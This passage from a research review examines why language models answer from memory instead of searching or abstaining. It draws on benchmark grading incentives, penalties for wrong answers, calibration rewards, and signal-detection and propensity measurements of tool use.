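Sun and colleagues ran a similar test in the other direction, telling models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. Averaged over six models, this removed 0.55 calls per easy task and 0.35 per hard task. The models dropped more of the calls they didn't need, so *g* was probably not zero. But they also dropped many they did need, and accuracy on hard tasks fell by 11 points. The link appears weak, at least in these models, and some of the apparent selectivity may again come from how hard the tasks look.

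Training provides another hint. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples in which it answered directly if it could and called a tool if it could not. If the model already had a clear signal that it needed a tool, this training might have taught it to act on that signal. But its calls rose from 0.94 per task to 1.00, while probe-guided replies reduced the number to 0.58 with slightly lower accuracy. These averages don't show which calls changed, and Sun and colleagues caution that a different kind of training might succeed.

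There is also direct evidence that defaults exist. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* found that Qwen3-8B had an 85% chance of calling a tool when a coding request was neutrally worded. Removing the part of the prompt that specifies the format of a tool call reduced the chance to almost nothing. With the full prompt, a request to "discuss" the code reduced the chance to 0.4% by activating features that work against a call. Switching off five of those features raised the call rate on such requests to 25.5%. The balance between a default and the features that oppose it was similar in all seven models tested. But the study varied the wording of the request, not whether the model needed the tool, so it shows how a default could outweigh a recognised need but not that this happens.

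A good test of the county clerk case would ask identically worded questions about many counties, some with a new clerk and some without. The evaluator would first check whether a need probe predicts the model's errors better than the text of the question does. If it doesn't, the model probably has no usable signal, and explanation (b) is enough. If it does, the evaluator could steer along the need direction and count the searches. An increase would show that the decision to search can respond to the signal, and a simple instruction might then be enough to make the model search where it should. If nothing changed, a missing link between the signal and the decision would be more likely, and fixing it would probably take training.

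How often a model uses tools can change a great deal without any change in how well it uses them. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), researchers trained an agent that operates a computer, and adding one term to its reward was enough to make it adopt tools that such models had rarely chosen. Its accuracy on seven held-out spreadsheet tasks that used tools did not improve. Its calls almost always ran without a technical error, but some achieved nothing, such as a text replacement that matched no text.

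## Does training reward quick, confident answers over checking?

If adding one term to a reward can make an agent use its tools more, other rewards may teach models to use them less. The best-known argument about training incentives is about guessing, and it must be extended to cover checking. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the first stage of training makes some false answers almost inevitable, and that later stages reward models for guessing when they are unsure. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

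The 2025 version includes an example similar to the county clerk one. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year, and none searched the web.

### Why pretraining produces false answers

DeepSeek-V3 went through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and then later stages of training. Kalai and colleagues asked it for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

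Pretraining can lead a model to guess. Suppose the training text never gives Kalai's birthday. The model can still learn that a sentence beginning "Kalai's birthday is" usually ends with a date. Its best prediction is to give each of the 365 dates the same small probability, and if it writes according to those probabilities, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It could avoid the error by always writing "I don't know", but then it would predict the text badly, because people seldom finish the sentence that way.

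The general result compares writing a true answer with the easier task of recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid answers and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test if we count it as accepting every answer to which it gives a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. If the model gets a fraction *w* of the test wrong, then

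error rate when writing ≥ 2*w* − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid answers, and δ measures a weak form of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. In the birthday example, each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It correctly rejects the wrong dates but also rejects the true date, which makes up half the test, so *w* is 0.5. There are two valid answers (the true date and "I don't know") and δ is zero, so the error rate must be at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 99.7%.

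Models also make errors on facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that had occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next one would be new. The bound is weaker for small data sets. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the full formula gives about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million. Country capitals appear many times, so the bound is uninformative about them, and models rarely get them wrong.

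The clerk of a rural county may well appear in the training text once or not at all, in which case this argument helps explain an invented name. It doesn't explain an outdated one, because it assumes the text is free of errors and the truth doesn't change. It also explains only why the model's memory is unreliable, not why the model relies on that memory when it could search.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

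Most influential tests of language models give credit for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so the scoring could shape how models behave even if nobody intends it to.

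The *Nature* version compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered the questions as written, then again with a note that only right answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
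| GPT-5-mini | Make a best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Make a best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini without the note, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With the note, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and moved slightly ahead.

One sentence in the prompt made GPT-5-mini attempt about 62 more questions in every hundred, but it got only about six more right. By default, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. So it had been abstaining mostly where it would have been wrong, which suggests that it had a useful signal about its own reliability.

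### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L*. Answering then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, which is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To reward a model for answering only when it is more than *t* likely to be right, we therefore set

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The penalty is 1 point for *t* = 0.5, 3 points for *t* = 0.75 and 9 points for *t* = 0.9. (The 2025 version mistakenly gives 2 points for *t* = 0.75.) Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. Otherwise, nothing in the question indicates whether the test is lenient, which favors a model that answers freely, or strict, which favors a cautious one.

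The test used a simple safeguard in which a model answers a question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. This is a kind of checking, though without an outside source. The table gives results on SimpleQA with no penalty stated. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with safeguard | Net score, without → with safeguard |
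|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The safeguard improved every net score and lowered every accuracy score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty level. The gain of one or two points at a penalty of zero is weaker evidence for the safeguard, because there the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

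Stating the penalty also didn't make the models cautious enough. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

### Objections and replies

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between making errors and declining to decide in 1970, and the SAT, a US college admissions test, used to deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but claim as their contribution the proposal that evaluators tell the model the penalty, and do so in the tests that developers already care about. Separate tests for hallucination have existed for years, but a model that does well on them can still be outscored on most other tests.

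Better search alone would not eliminate the problem, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find, and right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search fails. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, adds that false answers are still avoidable because a model can abstain.

Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a penalty for a wrong answer. A test that doesn't state one could usefully measure whether a model can judge how serious a mistake would be. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

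A bigger gap is that neither version includes a training experiment, so the results show which behaviour earns a higher score, but not that the scoring produced the behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, which counts against the simplest form of the argument. Gemini 4 Carbon, which abstains mostly on questions it would get wrong, also doesn't look like the product of right-or-wrong grading alone. Developers evidently respond to other things besides this incentive, and its strength remains uncertain.

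### From guessing to checking

Kalai and colleagues analyse the choice between answering and abstaining. Their arithmetic extends easily to a third option, looking the answer up, but the extension that follows is not theirs.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time from memory and 90% of the time after checking a source. Suppose also that training deducts 0.35 points for each check, perhaps because checking slows responses. The table gives the average score for each policy.

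| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer from memory | Abstain | Check, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | **0.60** | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | **0.45** |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0 | **0.25** |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | **0** | −0.35 |

Right-or-wrong grading favours answering at once. With *t* = 0.75, checking is the best policy and answering from memory is the worst. The model is equally good at checking in every row, so of two models with the same skill, one could end up checking by default and the other answering at once, because their developers scored them differently.

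The earlier cost-benefit rule still applies, with *m* and *k* for accuracy without and with a check and *c* for the check's cost. A wrong answer now costs 1 + *L*, because the model misses out on a point and pays the penalty as well, so checking scores higher than answering from memory when

(*k* − *m*) × (1 + *L*) > *c*

In the example, any penalty above a sixth of a point is enough to make checking the better of the two.

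A very large penalty can instead make it best to abstain without checking. With *t* = 0.9, an answer that is right 90% of the time scores no better on average than abstaining, and any deduction for the check makes it score worse. A developer who raised the penalty too far could produce a model that says "I don't know" when a search would probably have found the answer. Mistral Small behaved rather like this on recent news, though there is no evidence that a penalty was the cause.

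Suppose the model no longer has to treat all questions alike and can separate them into two equal groups. In one, memory is right 95% of the time and checking doesn't help. In the other, memory is right 25% of the time and checking raises this to 85%. Average accuracy is still 60% from memory and 90% with checking. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that checks only the second group scores 0.725, compared with 0.60 for never checking.

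Even a check that takes a lot of effort can therefore be worthwhile under right-or-wrong grading if the model has some signal of which answers are weak. The effort involved better explains why models that fit explanation (b), which lack that signal, don't check than why models that fit (c) don't. If a model already has that signal, training with a search tool should reward it for checking its weak answers.

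If checking carries no penalty, right-or-wrong grading rewards it whenever it improves accuracy, for example from 0.60 to 0.90. Abstaining earns nothing under that grading. The incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe would therefore, on its own, produce a model that never abstains but searches whenever searching helps, so something else has to explain why a model doesn't search.

### What could make checking unprofitable

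The most obvious way training could favor quick answers over checking is by penalizing long responses or tool calls. *SMART* (2025) describes a selective way to discourage needless calls. Its training set has more than 3,000 questions in three domains and contrasts areas where models do well with areas where they struggle. The worked solutions divide each problem into steps that need only the model's knowledge and steps that need a tool, so a model can learn to use the tool only where it is needed.

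A flat penalty for every tool call is cruder. If the model can't tell which answers are weak, it has to compare the penalty with the average benefit of checking, and in the example above it would stop checking altogether. A penalty could plausibly reduce tool use, as the reward in *Screenshots or Tools?* increased it. When Sun and colleagues told models in the prompt that tools were expensive, the models also dropped calls they needed. These results make it credible that a penalty would discourage checking, but they are not evidence that the developers of any particular chatbot penalized it for searching.

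A model may also have trained without a search tool, in which case it could earn a point only by answering from memory. That habit might persist after the developer adds a search tool, even if searching carries no penalty. Some of the most influential tests, such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, encourage this kind of training because they are multiple-choice exams that give credit only for the final choice. *SMART* adds that models learn a great deal from text without explicit training in recognising their own strengths and limitations, which would contribute to explanation (b).

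A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with a search tool and one without, and then give both the tool on new questions. If the copy trained without the tool searched less, even after seeing a few examples of how to use it, training without tools would be a likely cause. The effect can't be overwhelming in every product, since Kale's four models searched on around nine in ten of the questions whose answers had changed.

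The people or programs that grade the answers are another possible cause. Developers often train chatbots on human judgments of which reply is better. If the grader sees only the final reply, two replies that name the same clerk look identical, even if one model looked up the name and the other didn't. A wrong name may also go unnoticed. Let *d* be the chance that the grader notices a wrong answer, and suppose that an unnoticed error earns the same as a right answer. With no extra penalty for errors, a check then pays only when

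(*k* − *m*) × *d* > *c*

With the same accuracies as before and a penalty of 0.1 for checking, checking scores higher if the grader notices every error, because the benefit is 0.3. If the grader notices only one error in five, the benefit falls to 0.06 and answering from memory scores higher. A preference for confident wording would further favor answering from memory, because a model that searched and found conflicting sources would have to hedge, while one that didn't search could sound sure.

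WildBench, the only one of the ten tests that gives some credit for "I don't know", uses language models to grade replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. Its grading instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer that "I don't know" may score lower than a useful-looking reply that contains invented facts. They also cite evidence that language-model graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

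This is only indirect support for the idea that raters prefer confident answers to checked ones, because it concerns automated graders and compares answering with abstaining. Training on human feedback can also improve accuracy. According to the 2025 version, it has made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A rater can probably recognise a famous myth much more easily than a wrong name for the clerk of a rural county, so the same kind of training could correct the first error but not the second.

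### Rewarding calibration

Developers can instead discourage quick, confident answers by penalizing wrong ones. They can also have the model state its confidence, from 0 to 1, and reward it for accurate confidence as well as right answers. For example, a right answer could earn 1 point and a wrong one 0, minus the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence would then lose 0.81 points.

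If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². The model therefore can't gain by exaggerating its confidence, and being right more often still increases its expected reward. This reward addresses the damage that post-training can do to calibration.

It also changes the value of a check. In the running example, answering from memory with honest confidence scores 0.6² = 0.36, while checking scores 0.9² − 0.35 = 0.46. Checking now scores higher, although it scored lower under right-or-wrong grading with the same 0.35 deduction, because a check raises both the chance of being right and the confidence the model can safely state.

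The advantage doesn't apply to every question. If a check raises accuracy from 10% to 50%, it improves a right-or-wrong score by 0.40 but this reward by only 0.24. A reward for calibration could therefore encourage checks that settle a question but discourage those that leave the answer uncertain. Both calculations assume that the model can estimate, or learn to estimate, its accuracy with and without a check.

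### Training a model to distrust what it is given

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, trained models to reject bad advice, then tested whether they also rechecked bad information. The advice was a step-by-step plan for solving a problem. A separate model wrote both useful plans and plausible but misleading ones. On four kinds of task, misleading plans lowered the scores of all three leading models tested by 2 to 43 percentage points.

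The models first learned to imitate correct solutions to problems that came with a misleading plan. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for solving similar problems, whether or not they followed the plan. One model trained on mathematics and another on a simulated shopping website, and neither saw a useful plan during training.

After the first stage of training, the mathematics model was better at ignoring misleading plans but no longer benefited from useful ones. Useful plans raised its accuracy by 13.3 points before training but lowered it by 3.3 points after the first stage. Reinforcement learning then restored about half of the original benefit. The test had only 30 problems, so each one accounts for 3.3 points. The shopping results are more reliable because they cover 500 tasks. On those tasks, the first stage cut the harm from misleading plans from 9.8 points to 0.6, but it also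 cut the benefit of useful plans from 10.4 points to 2.8.

Wang and colleagues point out that a model that rejects only bad plans and one that ignores all plans would do equally well on the training examples, so the imitation stage could not distinguish them. Training a model to check has the same difficulty. If every training question needs a search, a model that always searches earns as much reward as one that can tell when a search is needed. To teach a model when to search, the developer would also have to include questions it can reliably answer from memory and penalize needless searches.

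### What a trained change shows about ability

Wang and colleagues then asked the models questions about stored records, without training them further. The models could always consult the full archive. In two of the three conditions, they also received a short summary, which was either reliable or corrupted.

| Model | Summary | Consulted the archive | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 100.0% | 21.1% |
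| Before training | Reliable | 72.2% | 95.6% |
| Before training | Corrupted | 65.6% | 10.0% |
| After imitation | None | 100.0% | 28.9% |
| After imitation | Reliable | 72.2% | 92.2% |
| After imitation | Corrupted | 72.2% | 14.4% |
| After both stages | None | 100.0% | 25.6% |
| After both stages | Reliable | 66.7% | 94.4% |
| After both stages | Corrupted | 74.4% | 13.3% |

Before training, the model consulted the archive on every question when it had no summary, so it was clearly able to do so. When it had a summary, it often answered without checking the archive, and slightly more often when the summary was corrupted. Similarly, a model that would otherwise search for the county clerk's name might skip the search if it remembers a name.

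After both stages of training, the model consulted the archive more often when the summary was corrupted than when it was reliable. The training had not rewarded it for rechecking stored records, so this behavior probably reflects a change in how readily the model relied on information it had received, and therefore in its disposition to check, rather than a new skill.

However, accuracy with corrupted summaries barely improved. When the models had no summary, they consulted the archive every time and still answered fewer than three in ten questions correctly. Most of their checks failed, which fits explanation (a) and suggests that checking more often could not have helped much. In this case the models had both a disposition to skip checks and a limited ability to carry them out, and the training seems to have affected mainly the disposition.

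The change is also small enough that it could be partly due to chance. If the test had 90 questions, which would fit the percentages, the trained model consulted the archive on eight more questions with corrupted summaries and got three more right.

A higher rate of checking after training is therefore good evidence about the original model's disposition only if its ability stayed much the same. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a little training can reveal an existing ability, and this applies here because the original model already consulted the archive whenever it had no summary. If it had never consulted the archive, and had started only after thousands of examples of how to search one, the training might have taught it how.

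## How can reluctance to check be measured separately from ability?

Suppose a model runs a search for only 30% of the questions that need one. It may be reluctant to search at all, or it may search often but on the wrong questions. To tell these apart, an evaluator also has to count how often the model searches when it doesn't need to.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small models on When2Call, a test in which the right response is sometimes a tool call and sometimes not. The models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, averaged over the two kinds of question. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most questions, including many where it shouldn't have. An instruction to use tools more would probably help gemma-2-9b and harm Phi-3.5-mini.

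### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to analyse experiments in which people report whether, for example, they heard a faint tone. Applied to a language model's tool use, the theory assumes that each question produces some amount of evidence that a tool is needed, and that the model calls the tool when this evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence is a theoretical quantity, so researchers can use the theory without locating it in the model's activations.

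The evidence varies from question to question, but is higher on average for questions that need a tool than for questions that don't. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive *c* means that the model is reluctant to call the tool, and a negative *c* means that it calls it readily.

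Let *H* be the share of needed cases in which the model calls the tool, and *F* the share of unneeded cases in which it does. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

Cheng and colleagues published the counts needed for this calculation. They classified a problem as needing a tool if the model being tested couldn't answer it reliably without one. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 438 of the 578 arithmetic problems for which it needed a tool, so *H* is 0.758. It also called the calculator on 1,526 of the 3,422 problems for which it didn't need one, so *F* is 0.446. The *z* values are 0.70 and −0.14, which give a *d*′ of 0.84 and a *c* of −0.28.

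On the factual questions of TruthfulQA, the same model searched in 69 of the 215 cases where a search was needed and 108 of the 602 where it wasn't. The *z* values for these two rates are −0.47 and −0.92, so *d*′ is 0.45 and *c* is 0.69.

Qwen3-8B was therefore weak at distinguishing needed calls from needless ones in both domains, but it was reluctant only on factual questions. Under the theory's assumptions, its sensitivity corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.72 on arithmetic and 0.63 on TruthfulQA. Instructing the model to search more would address its reluctance on factual questions, but it would still often search on the wrong ones.

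The same calculation for all four models gives:

| Model | Questions | Called when needed | Called when not needed | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 75.8% | 44.6% | 0.84 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 32.1% | 17.9% | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | Arithmetic | 30.3% | 15.2% | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-4B | TruthfulQA | 40.2% | 33.7% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 25.8% | 14.1% | 0.43 | 0.86 |
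| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 43.0% | 20.7% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic | 25.2% | 31.3% | −0.18 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TruthfulQA | 26.1% | 17.5% | 0.30 | 0.79 |

Llama-3.2-3B has a negative *d*′ on arithmetic because it used the calculator more often on problems it reliably solved than on those it didn't.

Qwen3-4B is mildly reluctant to search on TruthfulQA, with a criterion of 0.33. Cheng and colleagues describe it as overusing search because its 189 needless searches outnumber its 153 missed ones, but it had more than twice as many chances to search needlessly as to miss a search. They conclude that no uniform bias explains the errors, and the weak sensitivity in the table supports that. Still, three of the four models are reluctant on both sets of questions, and only Qwen3-8B is reluctant on one set but inclined to search on the other.

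### How reluctant is too reluctant?

A criterion of zero is neutral, but it is not necessarily the best threshold. The best one depends on how many questions need a tool and on how bad each kind of mistake is. If *N* is the number of unneeded cases divided by the number of needed ones, and *R* is the cost of a missed call divided by the cost of a needless one, the best criterion is

*c* = ln(*N* / *R*) / *d*′

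This formula also gives the value of *R* for which a model's actual threshold would be best. For Qwen3-8B, that value is about 7.5 on arithmetic and 2 on TruthfulQA. If a missed search were ten times as bad as a needless one, the best policy on TruthfulQA would be to search on practically every question, because the model is so poor at telling which questions need a search. A model with only moderate reluctance, as measured by *c*, can therefore still search far too rarely.

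These figures depend on the assumption that the evidence for needed and unneeded cases follows normal distributions with the same spread, which an evaluator can't test with one pair of rates. Suppose the evidence has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for unneeded cases, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for needed ones. The formula gives a *d*′ of 0.67 with the threshold at 0 and 1.0 with the threshold at 1, although the model's ability to discriminate is the same. Qwen3-8B had different thresholds in the two domains, so unequal spreads could explain part of the difference in its *d*′. An evaluator could check for this by measuring both rates under several prompts that make the model more or less ready to call.

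Comparing *c* across the two domains is even riskier. Dong and colleagues point out that a criterion calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on the test's mix of examples. If all the TruthfulQA questions look less like questions that need a tool, the midpoint between the two groups moves down and *c* rises, even if the model's threshold stays the same. The calculation therefore shows that Qwen3-8B tended not to search on TruthfulQA, but not that its threshold changed.

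### What low sensitivity leaves open

A high *d*′ with a high *c* would be good evidence for explanation (c), that the model registers doubt and answers anyway. The model would call tools more often when it needed them, but too rarely overall. A low *d*′ is harder to interpret. The model may have no useful information about its own reliability, which is explanation (b), or it may have that information but not use it in deciding when to call a tool, which is the missing link described earlier as one form of (c).

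The probe results help a little. Qwen3-8B's sensitivity is so low that no threshold would produce appreciably fewer mismatches than never calling a tool. When the need probe controlled the calls, mismatches fell below that level. If the equal-variance assumption is roughly right, the activations contain information about need that is not reflected in the model's tool calls, and changing the threshold alone could not recover it. As before, the evidence is much weaker for facts than for arithmetic.

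### Moving the threshold by itself

Signal detection theory is useful here only if readiness to act (the criterion) can change while sensitivity (*d*′) stays much the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models' judgments about texts and found it approximately true. In the 14 comparisons where responses had room to shift in either direction, attempts to bias the model reliably changed the criterion every time, but reliably changed *d*′ in only three. The criterion depended on both the model and its prompt, so evaluators should report it with the exact prompt wording.

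Dong and colleagues built a test that makes criteria comparable between models. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry or dangerously wet room, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. A rule scores how much closer to normal the tool would bring the room, and zero on that scale is the same for every model. They fitted a curve to the share of "Yes" answers at each score. The steepness of the curve measures sensitivity, and the score where the curve crosses 50% measures the criterion.

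Of the 21 models with a well-determined criterion, 18 said "Yes" less often than the rule warranted. Size alone didn't explain the difference, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria on opposite sides of zero. Some of the apparent reluctance was only a preference for the word "No". To test this, 16 models were asked "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "No" meant using it. Four showed little reluctance beyond that preference, while the other twelve remained reluctant.

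Changing the weights of four models to make them readier to act moved the criterion in all four without significantly changing sensitivity, and accuracy rose by one to five points. Training on the correct answers instead raised sensitivity and improved accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Reluctance may therefore be easier to change than sensitivity, but low sensitivity reduces accuracy more.

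A model's criterion on the physical questions was almost unrelated to its criterion on When2Call. So a model probably does not have one general level of reluctance that an evaluator could measure with questions about household appliances and apply to questions about county clerks. To measure a model's disposition to answer without searching, evaluators have to use questions where it can search.

### A scale for answering beyond one's knowledge

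Signal detection compares a model's behaviour on two groups of questions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead place the model and the questions on a single scale from −3 to +3. For ultracrepidarianism, a model near +3 makes claims about things it doesn't know, while a model near −3 holds back even when it should answer.

Each question has a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and a model should do well if its propensity θ lies between them. The probability of success is

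*P* = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*) is the logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first curve rises as θ passes the lower limit, and the second falls as θ passes the upper one. Their product is a hill, so both too little and too much of the propensity reduce success. The constant *A* and the steepness *a* are set so that the probability is 1 in the middle of the band and close to 0.5 at its ends.

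Suppose the right band is −2 to 1 and the basic steepness is 1. A model at −0.5 succeeds every time, one at 1 succeeds about 55% of the time, and one at 2 or −3 succeeds 14% of the time.

Ability is a special case with no upper limit, because more of it never makes success less likely. As the limit *u* goes to infinity, the falling curve becomes 1 everywhere and only the rising curve remains. That curve is the standard formula psychologists use to relate a person's ability to an item's difficulty.

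Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each propensity scale, so that lack of ability would seldom cause a mistake. GPT-4.1 assigned each question its limits, and software then estimated each model's propensity, θ, as the value that best fitted its successes and failures. With no system prompt, the twelve models ranged from −0.71 to 0.64 on the ultracrepidarianism scale. When a system prompt told a model to be more or less prudent, its θ usually matched the instruction closely, although Llama 3.2 stayed on the prudent side even when told to overreach.

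They also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They trained a classifier for each model on 18 ratings of the abilities that each question demands, then added a rating for ultracrepidarianism. The test used 360 questions with accompanying texts, and half of the texts did not contain the answer. For models instructed to be neutral, adding the rating raised the average AUROC from 0.673 to 0.689. On six benchmarks that were not designed around any propensity, adding ratings for three propensities raised it by 0.019 when the classifier's training data excluded the benchmark, and by a negligible 0.0015 when the data included it.

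These gains are small, though the larger one is unlikely to be due to chance. The added ratings also describe the questions rather than the model, so they show only that some questions require prudence, not that a model's own score on the scale predicts its mistakes.

The scale also measures a different choice from the one in the clerk example. A model can avoid answering beyond its knowledge by abstaining, so a score that indicates prudence does not show that the model would search. A model with a high score might search readily if it had a tool.

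In October, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities. Of its 8,376 questions, 252 concern ultracrepidarianism. GPT-4o wrote each question to fit a chosen band, and GPT-5.1 then estimated the band without seeing the choice. The estimated band matched the chosen one exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both ends were within one level of the chosen ends for 83.2%. These figures measure only agreement between two language models, since nobody knows the right band for certain.

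The battery does not yet include measurements of any model. None of its 28 propensities is a tendency to look things up, and its questions are for models that answer without tools. It also describes ultracrepidarianism as ultimately an attempt to please others or influence what they think. The scoring does not depend on that motive, so the scale can measure a disposition without assuming it.

### The Epistemic Honesty Quotient

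A third approach is to remove the model's tools and measure what it does when it probably can't know the answer. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) wrote 3,000 questions, divided equally among invented people and things, events after the model's training cut-off, very obscure facts, and documents with the requested value deleted. They tested 14 models in August 2026, with search and extended reasoning switched off.

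The Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ) combines three scores:

EHQ = 0.30 × *E*₁ + 0.45 × *E*₂ + 0.25 × *E*₃

*E*₁ is the share of questions on which the model abstains or hedges. *E*₂ is the share on which it avoids an unqualified wrong answer. *E*₃ is one minus the expected calibration error, counting only questions the model answered without hedging. The weights treat unqualified falsehoods as the worst outcome, and Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that other uses might need different weights.

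EHQ scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. To see whether the lower scorers couldn't extract an answer from a text, Şenol and colleagues restored the deleted value in 259 of the documents and asked again. The models answered 99.2% of these questions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini got all 259 right but had an EHQ of 0.41, while Claude 5 Sonnet made one mistake.

So the range of scores does not come from an inability to report a fact in front of the model. Şenol and colleagues caution that they deliberately chose an easy probe, and that a test hard enough to separate the models, such as a reasoning test, might well correlate with EHQ. A model could need considerable skill to recognise that a plausibly named institute doesn't exist, and copying a number from a short document doesn't test that skill. Low scores could therefore reflect a limited ability to detect gaps in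 memory as well as a disposition to answer regardless.

Only the document questions have a matched control, which allows a rough signal-detection calculation. The models held back in 96.6% of cases when the value was missing and failed to give it in only 0.8% when it was present. If we treat holding back as the response and pool all 14 models, *d*′ is about 4.2, far higher than any value in the table of tool calls. Language models can evidently tell very well whether a document contains an answer. The other three categories have no such control, so a high score there could come from good discrimination or from declining almost everything.

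GPT-5.4-mini is the most suggestive case. Its calibration score was the second best of the 14 models, but it abstained or hedged on only 28% of questions, the second-lowest rate. Explanation (c) would fit a model whose stated confidence tracks its accuracy but which answers anyway. However, GPT-5.4-mini's calibration score was only 0.63, which means an average gap of 37 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, and that is also consistent with (b).

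The exact scores are less certain than they look, because simple software classified the replies. In a sample of 560 replies, the software scored models about 14 points lower on restraint than human coders did. The gap was smaller for the four Claude models, which had the highest scores. They were still the top four under the human labels, but in a different order.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents blanket caution from scoring well by giving each of its 263 tasks a twin that differs in one detail, so that an agent should carry out one and decline or ask for clarification on the other. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. The paired score still combines the ability to tell the paired tasks apart with readiness to act, so an evaluator also needs the success rate on each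 kind of task to separate that ability from readiness.

### Changing the stakes and the wording

If a model answers from memory only because its threshold for checking is too high, raising the penalty for a wrong answer might lower that threshold. Experiments on abstention suggest that stating the penalty in the prompt often has little effect. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered almost everything, and their stated confidence barely changed.

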